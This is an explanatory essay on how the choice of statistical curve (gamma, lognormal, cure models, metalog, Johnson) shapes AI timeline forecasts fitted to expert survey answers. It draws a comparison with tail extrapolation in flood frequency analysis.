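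A better argument for the lognormal treats the waiting time itself as a product. Suppose HLMI needs some number of doublings in effective computing power, and each doubling takes some number of years. A forecaster might guess 20 doublings at 0.8 years each, for a total of 16 years, and consider each guess uncertain by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction (as an 80% range). If the two uncertainties are lognormal and independent, their product is lognormal with an 80% range from 5 to 50 years, which is almost exactly the lognormal curve in the example. Of the generating stories here, this one comes closest to how people reason about AI timelines. But the argument is circular, because two factors are too few for a limit theorem to make the product approximately lognormal, and the product has lognormal tails only if the forecaster's uncertainty about each factor already had them.

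Some forecasters defend the lognormal because of the shape of its hazard. Web Directions' *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, a summary of an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains "log-normal AGI timelines" as the view that artificial general intelligence will probably either arrive within a fairly short window, such as this decade, or become much less likely in each year afterward. Patel argues that growth in computing power can't continue at its recent pace, and he expects better algorithms to become the main source of progress after 2030. This argument supports a hazard that rises and then falls, which neither the gamma nor the Weibull can produce.

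Patel's account is a weaker argument for the lognormal formula. The fitted curve's hazard peaks 12 or 13 years after the survey, which would be about 2036 for the 2023 round, and by year 20 it has fallen only from 0.057 to 0.054 a year. Patel's account implies an earlier peak and a steeper drop. It also suggests that the hazard should settle at a lower level after the slowdown, since research on algorithms would continue, whereas the lognormal hazard keeps falling toward zero. Someone with this view could express it more faithfully by choosing a hazard for each decade and computing the CDF from those.

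### Not knowing which process applies

The engineering arguments concern large populations of similar parts that fail for one known reason. NIST stresses that these models mostly make sense for a single type of failure, so engineers should sort failures by cause before fitting a model. An AI forecast usually mixes causes. One person may give some weight both to the idea that larger versions of current systems will be enough and to the idea that the field still needs several discoveries. Each possibility has its own curve, and the person's overall forecast is a weighted average of these curves.

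Averaging over different possible constant hazards produces an overall hazard that falls over time. Suppose there is an even chance that the hazard is 0.2 a year (HLMI is close) or 0.02 a year (it is far off). The overall hazard starts at 0.11. After 20 years without HLMI, the 0.2 hazard has become very unlikely, and the overall hazard is down to about 0.025. It falls only because the years without HLMI are evidence that the hazard was 0.02 all along.

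This seems to be the best general reason to distrust the Weibull's endlessly rising hazard in the late tail, but it does not directly imply the lognormal. In the two-possibility example, the hazard falls to 0.02 and stays there. It falls toward zero only if the forecaster also allows for slower and slower possibilities without limit. If the unknown constant rate follows a gamma curve, which NIST calls a convenient and popular choice in reliability work, the chance of still waiting at time t is (b/(b + t))^a, where a and b describe the uncertainty about the rate. The hazard is then a/(b + t), which shrinks toward zero, and the late tail falls as a power of time.

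The log-logistic is the best-known distribution that has power-law tails, which are heavier than the lognormal's, and also allows the hazard to rise at first. Its odds of arrival by time t are (t/m)^β, where m is the median. According to *Fitting parametric distributions to survival data*, a set of University of Tartu lecture slides, its hazard resembles the lognormal's when the shape β is above 1, rising from zero to a peak and then declining. Fitted to the same two answers, the log-logistic has β = 1.91 and the same median as the lognormal, 15.8 years. But it gives a 0.5% chance of arrival within one year, about five times the lognormal figure, a 2.9% chance of arrival after more than 100 years, and about a 0.8% chance after more than 200.

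When a log-logistic curve's shape parameter β is 1 or less, its late tail is so heavy that the mean waiting time is infinite. This happens whenever the time to the 90% date is at least 81 times the time to the 10% date. For example, answers of 2 years for 10% and 200 years for 90% give a curve with a median of 20 years and an infinite mean.

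## Answers of "never" and curves that must reach 100%

The gamma, Weibull, lognormal and log-logistic curves all eventually rise to 100%, even when the log-logistic has an infinite mean waiting time. Under all of them, the milestone is certain to arrive and only the date is in doubt. No choice of shape and scale can express a forecaster's view that there is a 15% chance machines will never do every job better than people, perhaps because governments ban the research or a catastrophe ends it.

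### What analysts have done with "never"

ESPAI's fixed-probabilities question asks for a number of years, but a few people typed "never" or "infinity". In the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100,000,000 years. In the 2022 data, they used the largest number any other respondent gave. They report that the choice of upper bound made no difference to their analysis.

The squared-error rule explains part of this. Suppose a person answers 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and "never" for 90%. The rule gives almost no weight to the third answer, as with the answer of 150 years in the earlier example, so the number that stands in for "never" hardly matters. The fitted curve reaches 90% within about half a century, even though this person said the chance would never get that high.

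The number of years used to code "never" does matter when someone gives that answer at a lower probability. If a person answers 50 years for 10% and "never" for both 50% and 90%, the best-fitting gamma passes through the first answer and reaches 70%, midway between 50% and 90%, at the year that stands for "never". The fitted chance of arrival by year 500 is 14% if "never" is coded as 100,000,000 years, and 24% if it is coded as 10,000 years.

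Very few people answered "never" in 2023. Adamczewski lists a mean answer of 457,000 years to the question about a 90% chance of HLMI. If the 100,000,000-year entries, which stand for "never", account for nearly all of that mean, about one answer in 220 was "never", or roughly four people. The mean for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, so nobody can have answered "never" to that question. For FAOL, the same arithmetic gives about four people at 90%, three at 50% and two at 10%. Four curves among 774 can move the average by at most about half a percentage point at any date.

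A much larger group may have meant "never" without typing it. At least 15% of the people who got the fixed-years question about FAOL gave it a 0% chance within 50 years, which would be around 60 people. Some of them may think it impossible, and others may expect it next century. A gamma curve can stay below 1% for the first 50 years whether it reaches 50% after 200 years or after 20,000, so both curves fit three answers of 0% almost perfectly. For these respondents, the date when the fitted curve rises depends largely on where the computer started its search for the best fit.

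More respondents answer "never" in surveys that offer it as an option. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and included a "never" box. According to the results on PT-AI, the website of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2 of 170 respondents ticked the box for a 10% chance of HLMI, 7 for a 50% chance and 28 for a 90% chance. The last figure is 16.5%, compared with about 0.5% in ESPAI 2023. The surveys were a decade apart and sampled different people, so the box can't explain the whole gap, but its size suggests that some ESPAI respondents typed a large number because the form asked for one.

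Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. Among those who gave a date, the median for a 90% chance was 2075. If "never" counts as later than every date, the median of all answers falls at about the 60th percentile of the dated ones, so it is later than 2075.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) did something similar with a 2018 survey. It treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and discarded it before fitting gamma curves. Of the 164 people who finished the survey, 15 gave such an answer for AI that can do 99% of human tasks, and 5 of them also did so for AI that can do 50%. Some confirmed in the comment box that they meant "never". Discarding these answers is more candid than coding them as a date, because the curve at least describes a definite group, the people who think the milestone will come. But readers will take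 it for the view of everyone surveyed.

The missing option may also affect people who don't hold strong views. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, asked directly for the probability that AI will never have subjective experience, but its fixed-probabilities question had no "never" option. According to the paper, this may have made those forecasts earlier and less reliable. The fixed-probabilities format also produces the earlier forecasts in ESPAI. If someone thinks HLMI is only 80% likely to ever arrive, any number of years they enter for 90% is too early.

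### A warning about steep curves

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues raised this problem in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which analysed a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. They fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, then combined the fits by taking the median of each gamma parameter. The combined curve was steeper than one from a smoothing method that assumes no formula. They thought this was probably partly because a gamma curve must reach 100%, and told readers to keep that in mind when interpreting the far tail.

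Zhang and colleagues also averaged the fitted curves date by date, as ESPAI does. This gave a flatter result, even though it used the same gamma curves, all of which reach 100%. The gamma curves therefore explain only part of the steepness, and some of it must come from how the team combined people's forecasts. The warning still applies to ESPAI's published curves, because each person's curve must reach 100% before anyone averages it.

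### A curve with a ceiling

Statisticians who study survival times have a standard remedy, which Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, trace back to the 1940s. Some cancer patients relapse and others never do, so a *cure model* describes the two groups separately. Applied to a forecast, it reads

F(t) = p × G(t)

Here p is the chance that the milestone ever arrives, and G is the CDF of its arrival date if it does. G can be any ordinary CDF that rises to 100%, such as a gamma or a Weibull. F therefore levels off at p, and the survival function levels off at 1 − p.

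The ceiling changes how a forecast behaves after a long wait. Suppose the ceiling p is 80% and G reaches 90% at year 50. The chance of arrival by then is 72%, and the remaining 28% includes the 20% chance of "never". If there has been no arrival by year 50, the chance of "never" is therefore 20/28, or about 71%. The forecast's hazard eventually falls toward zero, even if G is a Weibull whose own hazard rises without limit. The mean waiting time is infinite for any p below 100%, so the mean of G is the only mean worth quoting.

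### Why three low answers can't reveal the ceiling

One might hope to estimate p from the answers that people already give. It rarely works. The median answers to the fixed-years question about FAOL were 0%, 2% and 10%, for 10, 20 and 50 years. Treat them as one person's view and choose a Weibull curve for G. For any p above 10%, some Weibull passes exactly through the second and third answers, and three of the possibilities look like this:

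| Chance that FAOL ever arrives (p) | By year 10 | By year 20 | By year 50 | By year 100 | By year 200 | By year 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 2% | 10% | 31% | 72% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 2% | 10% | 28% | 47% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 19% | 20% | 20% |

The three curves differ by at most 0.1 percentage points at the dates in the question, and a person who types "0%" for year 10 doesn't mean to distinguish 0.5% from 0.6%. But by year 200, the curves range from 20% to 72%. In the first row, FAOL is certain to arrive eventually, with an even chance by about year 142. In the last row, it probably never arrives, but if it does, it has an even chance of arriving within 50 years. The answers show only that p is at least the highest probability the person gave.

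Mudunkotuwa and colleagues distinguish between knowing F exactly and estimating it from data. Someone who knew the whole of F, out to the distant future, could work out p and G exactly for gamma, Weibull, lognormal and log-logistic curves. With real data, the observations must also continue until everyone who is going to relapse has done so, because until then a cured patient and one who will relapse later look the same. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) states the same requirement, that the curve for patients who can still relapse must come close to zero within the study.

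Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a rule for judging whether a study followed its patients for long enough. It divides the chance that a patient who isn't cured is still free of relapse when the study ends by the same chance for all patients. The follow-up counts as long enough if the result is below 0.05. In the table, the equivalent figure at year 50 is about 0.89 for the 50% row and 0.56 for the 20% row. The rule was made for patient data, but both figures are more than ten times the limit, so there is little doubt that the survey answers fall short.

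Fitting such a model too early can give unreliable estimates. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite an analysis of six cancer trials, each at an earlier and a later date. The early estimates of mean survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, in a direction nobody could have predicted. Doctors can wait for more data, but an AI milestone arrives once or not at all. Here p is a person's degree of belief, so the practical way to learn it is to ask that person.

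The fixed-probabilities format has a different weakness. Anyone who gives a date for 90% commits to a p of at least 90%, whether or not they believe it. If their doubt is greater than 10%, the format hides it and the two-part formula can't recover it.

### Asking for the two parts separately

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters, asked for both parts in its eighth wave, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which LEAP defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

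Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, supposing that it happens. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert answered 80% to the first part. For the second, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the two parts gives the overall forecast:

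| Year | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall curve reaches 50% when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Drawing a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 answers puts that at about 2057. In LEAP's post, the heading over these results gives experts "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and omits the condition, so someone who reads only the heading will place the overall median about seven years too early. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is likewise 40%.

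The cutoff at 2100 makes p easy to define and to answer. But p is only the chance of the event by 2100, so the remaining 20% covers both "after 2100" and "never" without separating them. A gamma distribution through the 2039 and 2065 answers, counted from 2026, has its median within a year of 2050, but it leaves about 4% of the probability after 2100, which the condition rules out. An analyst who wants a smooth curve would have to cut it off at 2100 and scale up the rest.

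The overall column multiplies the medians of two separate answers, which doesn't always give the median of the products. Suppose one panelist gives 100% for the first part and a 20% conditional chance by 2050, a second gives 80% and 50%, and a third gives 30% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the panelists' overall chances are 20%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. The shortcut is exact if the panelists rank in the same order on both answers, so that those who think AGI more likely also expect it sooner. That tendency seems plausible, but only the individual answers could confirm it. An analyst who has those answers should multiply each person's two answers before combining people.

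The question also depends on panelists agreeing that AGI exists, which could happen years after a system first meets the definition, or never happen because they disagree about what counts as an occupation. Some of the 20% may therefore cover futures where AGI exists but half the panel doesn't agree that it does. ESPAI asked when HLMI would be feasible, and its definition includes physical work, so LEAP's 80% can't simply be used as the missing p for an ESPAI curve.

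## Curves that pass through every answer

A gamma curve usually misses at least one of a person's three answers. Decision analysts, who turn expert judgments into inputs for business and engineering choices, have built several kinds of curve designed to pass through all three. Each kind still needs a rule for spreading the first and last 10% of the probability, and the rules differ.

### Spreading the probability evenly

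Roger Cooke's Classical Model, a protocol for eliciting expert judgments, uses the simplest construction. Experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. TU Delft's *How to construct experts' distributions* explains the reasoning with an expert who answers 10, 40 and 65. This expert puts 45% of the probability between 10 and 40 but doesn't say that some values in that range are likelier than others, so the method treats them all as equally likely.

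On the median triple of 5, 20 and 50 years, the method spreads 40% of the probability evenly between years 5 and 20, and another 40% evenly between years 20 and 50. It can't spread the outer 10% shares evenly over unlimited time, so the curve needs a start and an end. Cooke's usual convention extends the range between the lowest and highest answers, here 45 years, by 10% at each end, so the curve runs from year 0.5 to year 54.5. It gives arrival no chance in the first six months, a 1.1% chance within one year, 3.3% within two and 100% within 54.5.

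The density jumps from 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points a year at year 50, so the curve makes arrival more likely in year 51 than in year 49, though nothing in the answers supports this. The hazard then climbs from 0.22 a year toward infinity as the curve nears its upper endpoint. If the analyst instead spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, as Cooke's method allows for quantities that span a wide range, the endpoints move to years 4.0 and 62.9, and the chance of arrival within three years is zero.

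In a panel, Cooke's range covers every expert's answers to the question. Suppose a second expert gives a 90% chance that the wait will be 500 years or less. The first expert's last 10% now stretches to 549.5 years, and the first expert's chance of a wait beyond 100 years rises from 0% to 9%. If the second expert answers "never" and the analyst codes it as 100,000,000 years, as in the 2023 ESPAI data, the first expert has almost a 10% chance of waiting more than a million years.

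The construction also depends on the outer answers being close to 0% and 100%. The median answers to ESPAI's fixed-years question about HLMI were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. With a 10% overshoot, the curve ends at year 43, so half of the probability falls in the last three years.

Hadlock and Bickel object in *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* that spreading probability evenly can't produce natural shapes such as a bell curve, and that it misrepresents an expert whose beliefs vary smoothly. Both objections are fair, but the method has the advantage that its assumption about the tail is easy to see. Hardly anyone would mistake an abrupt drop at year 54.5 for the expert's opinion.

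### Metalog curves

The *metalog*, which the decision analyst Tom Keelin published in 2016, gives a smooth curve. Its formula is a quantile function, so it takes a probability p and returns a time. Khokhlov (2021) sets it out in *Conditional Value at Risk and Partial Moments for the Metalog Distributions*. With three terms it is

Q(p) = a₁ + a₂ · ln(p/(1 − p)) + a₃ · (p − 0.5) · ln(p/(1 − p))

The logarithm of the odds is zero at p = 0.5, so a₁ is the median. The second term sets the spread and the third makes the curve lopsided. Each answer gives one linear equation in a₁, a₂ and a₃, so three answers determine them without a search for a best fit.

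The formula allows negative times, so applying it directly to 5, 20 and 50 years gives a 4% chance that HLMI arrived before the survey. The usual fix is to make Q(p) the logarithm of the time, which rules out negative times. The three numbers are then 3.00, 0.52 and −0.27.

Some sets of answers don't give a valid curve, because a quantile function has to rise with p. A 60% date can't come before a 50% date. Differentiating the formula shows that it rises everywhere if a₂ is positive and the absolute value of a₃ is less than about 1.667 times a₂. For answers at 10%, 50% and 90%, this means the 50% date must lie between one sixth and five sixths of the way from the 10% date to the 90% date on the logarithmic scale. If the outer answers are 5 and 50 years, any median between about 7 and 34 years gives a valid curve. Someone who answers 5, 40 and 50 years, perhaps because they see a small chance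 of early success and otherwise expect slow progress, has no three-term metalog of this kind.

The metalog's tails come from the logistic distribution that Keelin started with. On the logarithmic scale, the chance of a very long wait falls as a power of its length. For the median triple, each doubling of a long wait divides the chance of waiting even longer by about six.

The choice of lower bound also affects the upper tail. In SAS's *Fitting a distribution to an expert's opinion*, a blog post by the statistician Rick Wicklin, a contractor says that a building project has a 10% chance of taking at most 17 working days, a 50% chance of at most 24, and a 90% chance of at most 35. Wicklin assumes that no such project takes less than 10 days and fits a metalog, which gives a 99% chance of at most 56 days, a level the contractor was not asked about. With a lower bound of zero, the 99% figure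 would be 53 days, and with no bound it would be 48, although all three curves match the contractor's answers exactly.

### Johnson curves

Hadlock and Bickel built a family that fits any 10%, 50% and 90% answers, provided that they increase and lie above a lower bound the analyst chooses. With a bound of zero, the logarithm of the p-quantile is

ln Q(p) = ln θ + λ · sinh(arcsinh(δz) + arcsinh(nδc))

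Here z is the standard normal quantile for p, and c is its value at 90%, about 1.28. The function sinh is the hyperbolic sine, and arcsinh is its inverse. The other four numbers, θ, λ, δ and n, are calculated directly from the answers. For the median triple, θ is 50, λ is 1.20 and δ is 0.59. The value of n is −1 because 20 is closer to 50 than to 5 on a logarithmic scale. If the median were halfway on that scale, at 15.8 years, n would be 0 and the curve would be the lognormal from the earlier comparison.

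For large positive or negative z, the right-hand side is nearly a straight line in z, so both tails are lognormal, but with different spreads. The median triple gives a σ of about 1.44 in the early tail and 0.35 in the late tail, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary lognormal through the 10% and 90% answers. The formula extends the asymmetry of the three answers into both tails.

A curve that is guaranteed to be valid may still not be sensible. The metalog gives no valid curve for answers of 5, 40 and 50 years. The Johnson curve for the same answers is valid, but it reaches 99% at year 51.4, which puts nine tenths of the probability after year 50 into less than a year and a half.

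Hadlock and Bickel later addressed the limit to lognormal tails in *The Generalized Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distribution System* (2019). They replaced the normal quantile z with the quantile of another symmetric distribution, which they call the *kernel*, and showed how to add a separate tail parameter. A logistic kernel gives heavier tails than the normal one without changing the three matched answers.

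| Curves through 5, 20 and 50 years | Even spreading | Johnson, normal kernel | Johnson, logistic kernel | Metalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 6 months | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Within 1 year | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Within 2 years | 3.3% | 2.3% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 99% date | year 54 | year 85 | year 99 | year 122 |
| Beyond 100 years | 0% | 0.35% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Beyond 200 years | 0% | about 1 in 180,000 | about 1 in 1,900 | about 1 in 360 |

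Except for the even spreading, the curves agree to within about a factor of two on the chance of arrival within one year, a closer match than among the gamma, Weibull and lognormal. Their late tails still differ just as much. The metalog puts the chance of a wait beyond 200 years at about 500 times the figure from the Johnson curve with a normal kernel.

A Cauchy kernel gives an even heavier tail, with a 3% chance of a wait beyond 200 years, but it also puts 4.3% of the probability in the first six months, nearly half of what it assigns to the first five years. In a 2025 review, Perepolkin and colleagues advise against using the Cauchy kernel in a related family, the Myerson distributions, because the density spikes near the lower bound. Another drawback of the Myerson curves for timelines is that the three answers determine the lower bound. For the median triple, it falls ten years before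 the survey, and the version with a normal kernel gives a 2% chance that HLMI had already arrived.

### Adamczewski's flexible curves

In the reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI data, Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with curves he designed and calls flexible distributions. They are based on interpolation theory, the mathematics of drawing smooth curves through given points. He describes them as simple and smooth, and says they can match three or more CDF points exactly and can have a lower bound, an upper bound, both or neither. Switching to them barely changed the combined forecast.

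The algorithm is proprietary, but Adamczewski has published every fitted curve from the analysis, and anyone can try the method through the web interface of his software, MakeDistribution. Readers can check what probability a respondent's curve gives to year 2 or year 200, but they can't find out why the algorithm produced that number. This matters little in the middle of the curve, where any smooth line through the same points will be similar, but in the tails the undisclosed algorithm determines the forecast.

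Adamczewski turned to these curves partly because he knew of no three-parameter family that could fit any three points. The Johnson family nearly qualifies. With its lower bound fixed at zero, it has three parameters and fits every increasing set of answers to a fixed-probabilities question. That covers half of the ESPAI sample, except for people who gave the same date twice.

The other half answered fixed-years questions, and for them his remark is correct. Hadlock and Bickel's formulas need probabilities that are symmetric around 50%, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. Fixed-years respondents can give any probability, and the median answers about HLMI were 10%, 30% and 50%. Perepolkin, Goodrich and Sahlin (2023), in *Hybrid elicitation and quantile-parametrized likelihood*, set the Johnson and Myerson families aside for this reason. An analyst can still search the Johnson family numerically for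 a curve through asymmetric points, but one may not exist. For example, no curve in the 10–50–90 version of the family passes through 1% by year 10, 2% by year 20 and 10% by year 50.

The metalog accepts asymmetric probabilities, and a valid curve with as many terms as answers passes through all of them. The metalog can't accept a probability of 0% or 100%, because the log odds would be infinite. That excludes much of the data, since the median answer for FAOL within 10 years was 0%.

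An exact fit can change greatly when one answer changes slightly. The median FAOL answers for 20 and 50 years were 2% and 10%. Replacing the 0% for year 10 with 0.6% gives a three-term metalog through all three points with a median of about 210 years. Replacing it with 1% also gives a valid curve, but its median is about 17,600 years. The two replacements differ by only 0.4 percentage points, and a respondent typing whole numbers couldn't express the difference.

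A two-parameter curve would have left that difference as a small misfit. Some misfit is useful when the answers are rough, and *Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making* (2022) takes this view of elicited quantiles in general, treating them as a preliminary guess that is open to errors of judgment and should not count as a "gold standard".

These methods fix the poor fits that Adamczewski found with the gamma distribution. But the probability beyond a respondent's outermost answers depends on a 10% overshoot, a logistic starting point, a kernel or an unpublished algorithm, none of which comes from the respondent.

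### Asking for a 1% or 99% date

The most direct way to learn about the tail is to ask forecasters about it. If someone gives 150 years as the 99% date, the chance of a longer wait is 1%, whatever formula the analyst then uses. If their 90% date is no later than 100 years, the chance of a wait beyond 100 years must lie between 1% and 10%. The analyst still has to guess how the probability is spread beyond year 150, but only 1% is left to spread instead of 10%.

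An extra answer can also help choose the family. Perepolkin and colleagues rank quantile-based distributions by how heavy their tails are for the same degree of lopsidedness. They suggest fitting one, asking the expert for a further quantile outside the original three, and moving to a heavier-tailed family if the answer is more extreme than the curve implies. The new curve may not match the extra answer exactly, but it should come closer. An analyst who wants an exact match can use a metalog with more terms, though a valid curve may not exist.

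In the table above, the 99% dates of the three smooth curves are 85, 99 and 122 years, far enough apart for a respondent to prefer one. The early tails are harder to choose between, because the 1% dates are 1.3, 0.8 and 1.0 years, and anybody answering in whole years would type 1 for all of them. Asking for the chance of arrival within one year has the same problem, since the curves give 0.6%, 1.3% and 1.0%, which all round to 1%. That question could still expose a bad fit, such as the Cauchy kernel, which gives 5%.

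People seem to judge quantiles less well the more extreme they are. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) reports that performance tends to worsen in this way, citing calibration studies from 1982 that compare people's stated probabilities with what turns out to be true. In the experience it describes, however, experts may find moderate quantiles harder to judge, so the best-calibrated questions may not be the ones they are comfortable answering. The paper recommends asking the questions they are comfortable with, and in its example the team asked for the 5% and 95% points.

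*Elicitation of Weibull priors* (2010) handles the problem by requiring the fitted distribution to match exactly only the answer that seems most trustworthy for each expert. This is often the one near the median, because experts usually find extreme values harder to talk about. In the paper's example, two experts on a device in French nuclear plants both gave 250 months as its typical lifetime, but one gave a range of 200 to 300 months and the other 100 to 500.

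This suggests using a 99% answer to check the curve, not as a fourth point the curve must pass through. Even then, the respondent's imprecision affects the far tail. Suppose a respondent hesitates between 100 and 120 years for the 99% date. That difference is small, given that O'Hagan's course participants gave about the same travel time for "95% sure" as for "almost sure". But the analyst would pick the Johnson curve with the logistic kernel if the answer is 100 and the metalog if it is 120, and the metalog gives about five times the chance of a wait beyond 200 years.

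## What flood hydrology learned about extrapolation

Asking forecasters for a 99% date moves their last answer further out, but a formula still determines the forecast beyond it. Hydrologists have faced this problem for decades. A dam may have to withstand a flood that comes once in 10,000 years on average, on a river that has been measured for only 50 years.

Hydrologists estimate the size of rare floods with *flood frequency analysis*. They take the highest flow at a river gauge in each year on record, in cubic metres per second, which usually gives them 20 to 60 numbers. They then fit a curve from a chosen family to these numbers and read off the size of a much rarer flood. Kidson and Richards (2005), in *Flood frequency analysis*, call every version of this method extrapolation, and note that nobody can test the choice of family for extreme floods within human timescales.

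The curve here describes flood sizes rather than dates. F(x) is the probability that the year's highest flow stays below x, and the tail that matters contains the largest floods.

### Return periods

The *return period* of a flood is the average time between floods at least that large. It equals 1/(1 − F(x)), so the 100-year flood is the flow that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year.

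The term "100-year flood" misleads people. The Hydrologic Frequency Analysis Work Group's *Bulletin 17-B Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency Frequently Asked Questions* (2005), a US federal document, includes a homeowner's question about whether a 100-year flood last year means 99 safe years. It doesn't, because the chance is 1% every year, even after 99 years without such a flood. The chance of at least one in N years is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 10% over ten years, 26% over a 30-year mortgage and 63% over a century.

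The hazard of a 100-year flood is constant, so a hydrologist who knows the flood's size also knows roughly how the waiting time for it behaves. The hard part is finding that size. With HLMI, forecasters disagree about how the hazard changes over time.

### Light and heavy tails

A year's highest flow is the largest of many flows, and *extreme-value theory* is the mathematics of largest values. Suppose somebody takes the maximum of n independent draws from one distribution and rescales it as n grows. If the maximum settles into any fixed distribution, it must be a *generalized extreme value* (GEV) distribution:

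F(x) = exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the chance of a flood exceeding a given size falls only as a power of that size, so the tail is heavy. If ξ is negative, floods have a maximum possible size. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the *Gumbel* distribution, exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/σ)), whose tail is exponential.

The theorem reduces the choice among many families of distributions to the value of one number, but that number controls the tail, and the theorem doesn't determine it. Rivers also meet the theorem's conditions only loosely, because one day's flow depends on the day before, and snowmelt and summer storms produce different kinds of flood.

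*Effect of tail behavior assumptions on flood predictions* (Shen, Bryson and Ochoa, 1980) shows how much the assumed tail affects predicted floods. Under a Gumbel curve, the n-year flood is close to μ + σ ln n when n is large. If μ isn't negative, the n₁-year flood can therefore be at most ln n₁/ln n₂ times the n₂-year flood. For example, the 10,000-year flood is at most ln(10,000)/ln(100) = 2 times the 100-year flood.

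Under a heavy-tailed curve, the n-year flood grows like n^(1/k), where a smaller k means a heavier tail. The 10,000-year flood is then about 100^(1/k) times the 100-year flood, which is 3.2 times for k = 4, 10 times for k = 2 and 100 times for k = 1. In most of the US records that Shen and colleagues analysed, the best-fitting heavy-tailed curve had no finite variance (k of 2 or less), and often no finite mean either (k of 1 or less). It is hard to believe that many rivers have a 10,000-year flood a hundred times their 100-year flood, so the low values of k probably come more from short records, which determine k poorly, than from the rivers themselves.

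The table shows where the distribution families diverge, using an invented river with a 2-year flood of 100 cubic metres per second and a 20-year flood of 200. Each curve passes exactly through both values. The power-law curve is a GEV with a lower limit of zero and a k of about 3.8.

| Return period | Gumbel | Lognormal | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 years | 144 | 143 | 135 |
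| 10 years | 172 | 172 | 165 |
| 20 years | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 years | 263 | 267 | 309 |
| 1,000 years | 351 | 368 | 570 |
| 10,000 years | 440 | 479 | 1,053 |

Between the 2-year and 20-year floods, the curves differ by about 6% at most. Errors in estimating the largest flows can exceed 25%, so a few decades of data could hardly tell the curves apart. The 10,000-year flood is 2.4 times as large under the power law as under the Gumbel. The probabilities differ even more. A flood of 440 comes once in 10,000 years under the Gumbel and about once in 380 years under the power law.

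The lognormal is heavy-tailed by the strict definition, but it stays within 10% of the Gumbel up to the 10,000-year flood. That definition describes behavior in the limit, which may lie far beyond any flood an engineer cares about.

### Surprising floods

In 2002 the River Kamp in Austria rose to a peak flow about three times as large as any in the previous 100 years. A comparable flood on the invented river would be 790, three times the Gumbel curve's 100-year flood. Its return period is about 90 million years under the Gumbel and about 3,400 years under the power law.

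Freak floods are more likely to turn up in a search across thousands of rivers, but the number to expect under each distribution can be calculated. The Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's *Review of Applied European Flood Frequency Analysis Methods* (2012) describes a database of 162,813 yearly maxima from 4,105 sites. If every site behaved like the invented river under the Gumbel, the chance of finding even one such flood in the database would be about 0.2%. Under the power law, one would expect nearly fifty, although neighbouring gauges often record the same storm. Records from a whole continent might therefore distinguish the two tails, which a single river's record can't do.

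In a comparison that Kidson and Richards reproduce, the 1993 flood on the Mississippi at Keokuk, Iowa, has a return period of about 100 years under a power law and more than 1,000 years under the official US curve. Part of the gap comes from the data, because the official curve used the highest flow of each year and the power law used every large peak. The power law also fits the smaller yearly floods badly.

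Kidson and Richards take such cases as a sign that the usual curves make great floods look too rare. But van der Spuy and du Plessis (2022), in *Flood frequency analysis*, conclude from their experience with more than 850 analyses in South Africa that the usual curves often grossly overestimate rare floods. A 10,000-year flood can happen to fall within a 50-year record, and an analyst who treats it as typical of those 50 years will bend the whole curve upward. Their example is South Africa's "regional maximum flood", an estimate of the largest flood to expect at a site. One study estimated its return period at about 200 years, and another at between 10,000 and 100,000 years.

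The disagreement is about whether an extraordinary flood in a short record is bad luck or evidence of a heavy tail, which nobody can tell from that record alone.

### Good fits don't identify the tail

Kobierska, Engeland and Thorarinsdottir, in *Evaluation of design flood estimates*, compared five families on 280 Norwegian gauges with at least 30 years of data and found that no family was best on every measure. They drew random samples of 30 to 90 years from each record, fitted every family to each sample, and compared the results with the full record. The GEV and the generalized logistic, each with three parameters, gave the most reliable predictions, but estimates from the two-parameter Gumbel changed less from one sample to the next. That stability matters in Norway, where dam owners must reassess their dams every 20 years and a changed estimate can be expensive.

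The team expected short records to favour two-parameter families, but found no clear record length at which to switch. Because the shortest records were 30 years long, it could check predictions of particular flood levels only up to the 30-year flood, but Norway's guidelines call for estimates of 200- to 1,000-year floods. So even this large test compares the families mainly on a part of the curve where they barely differ.

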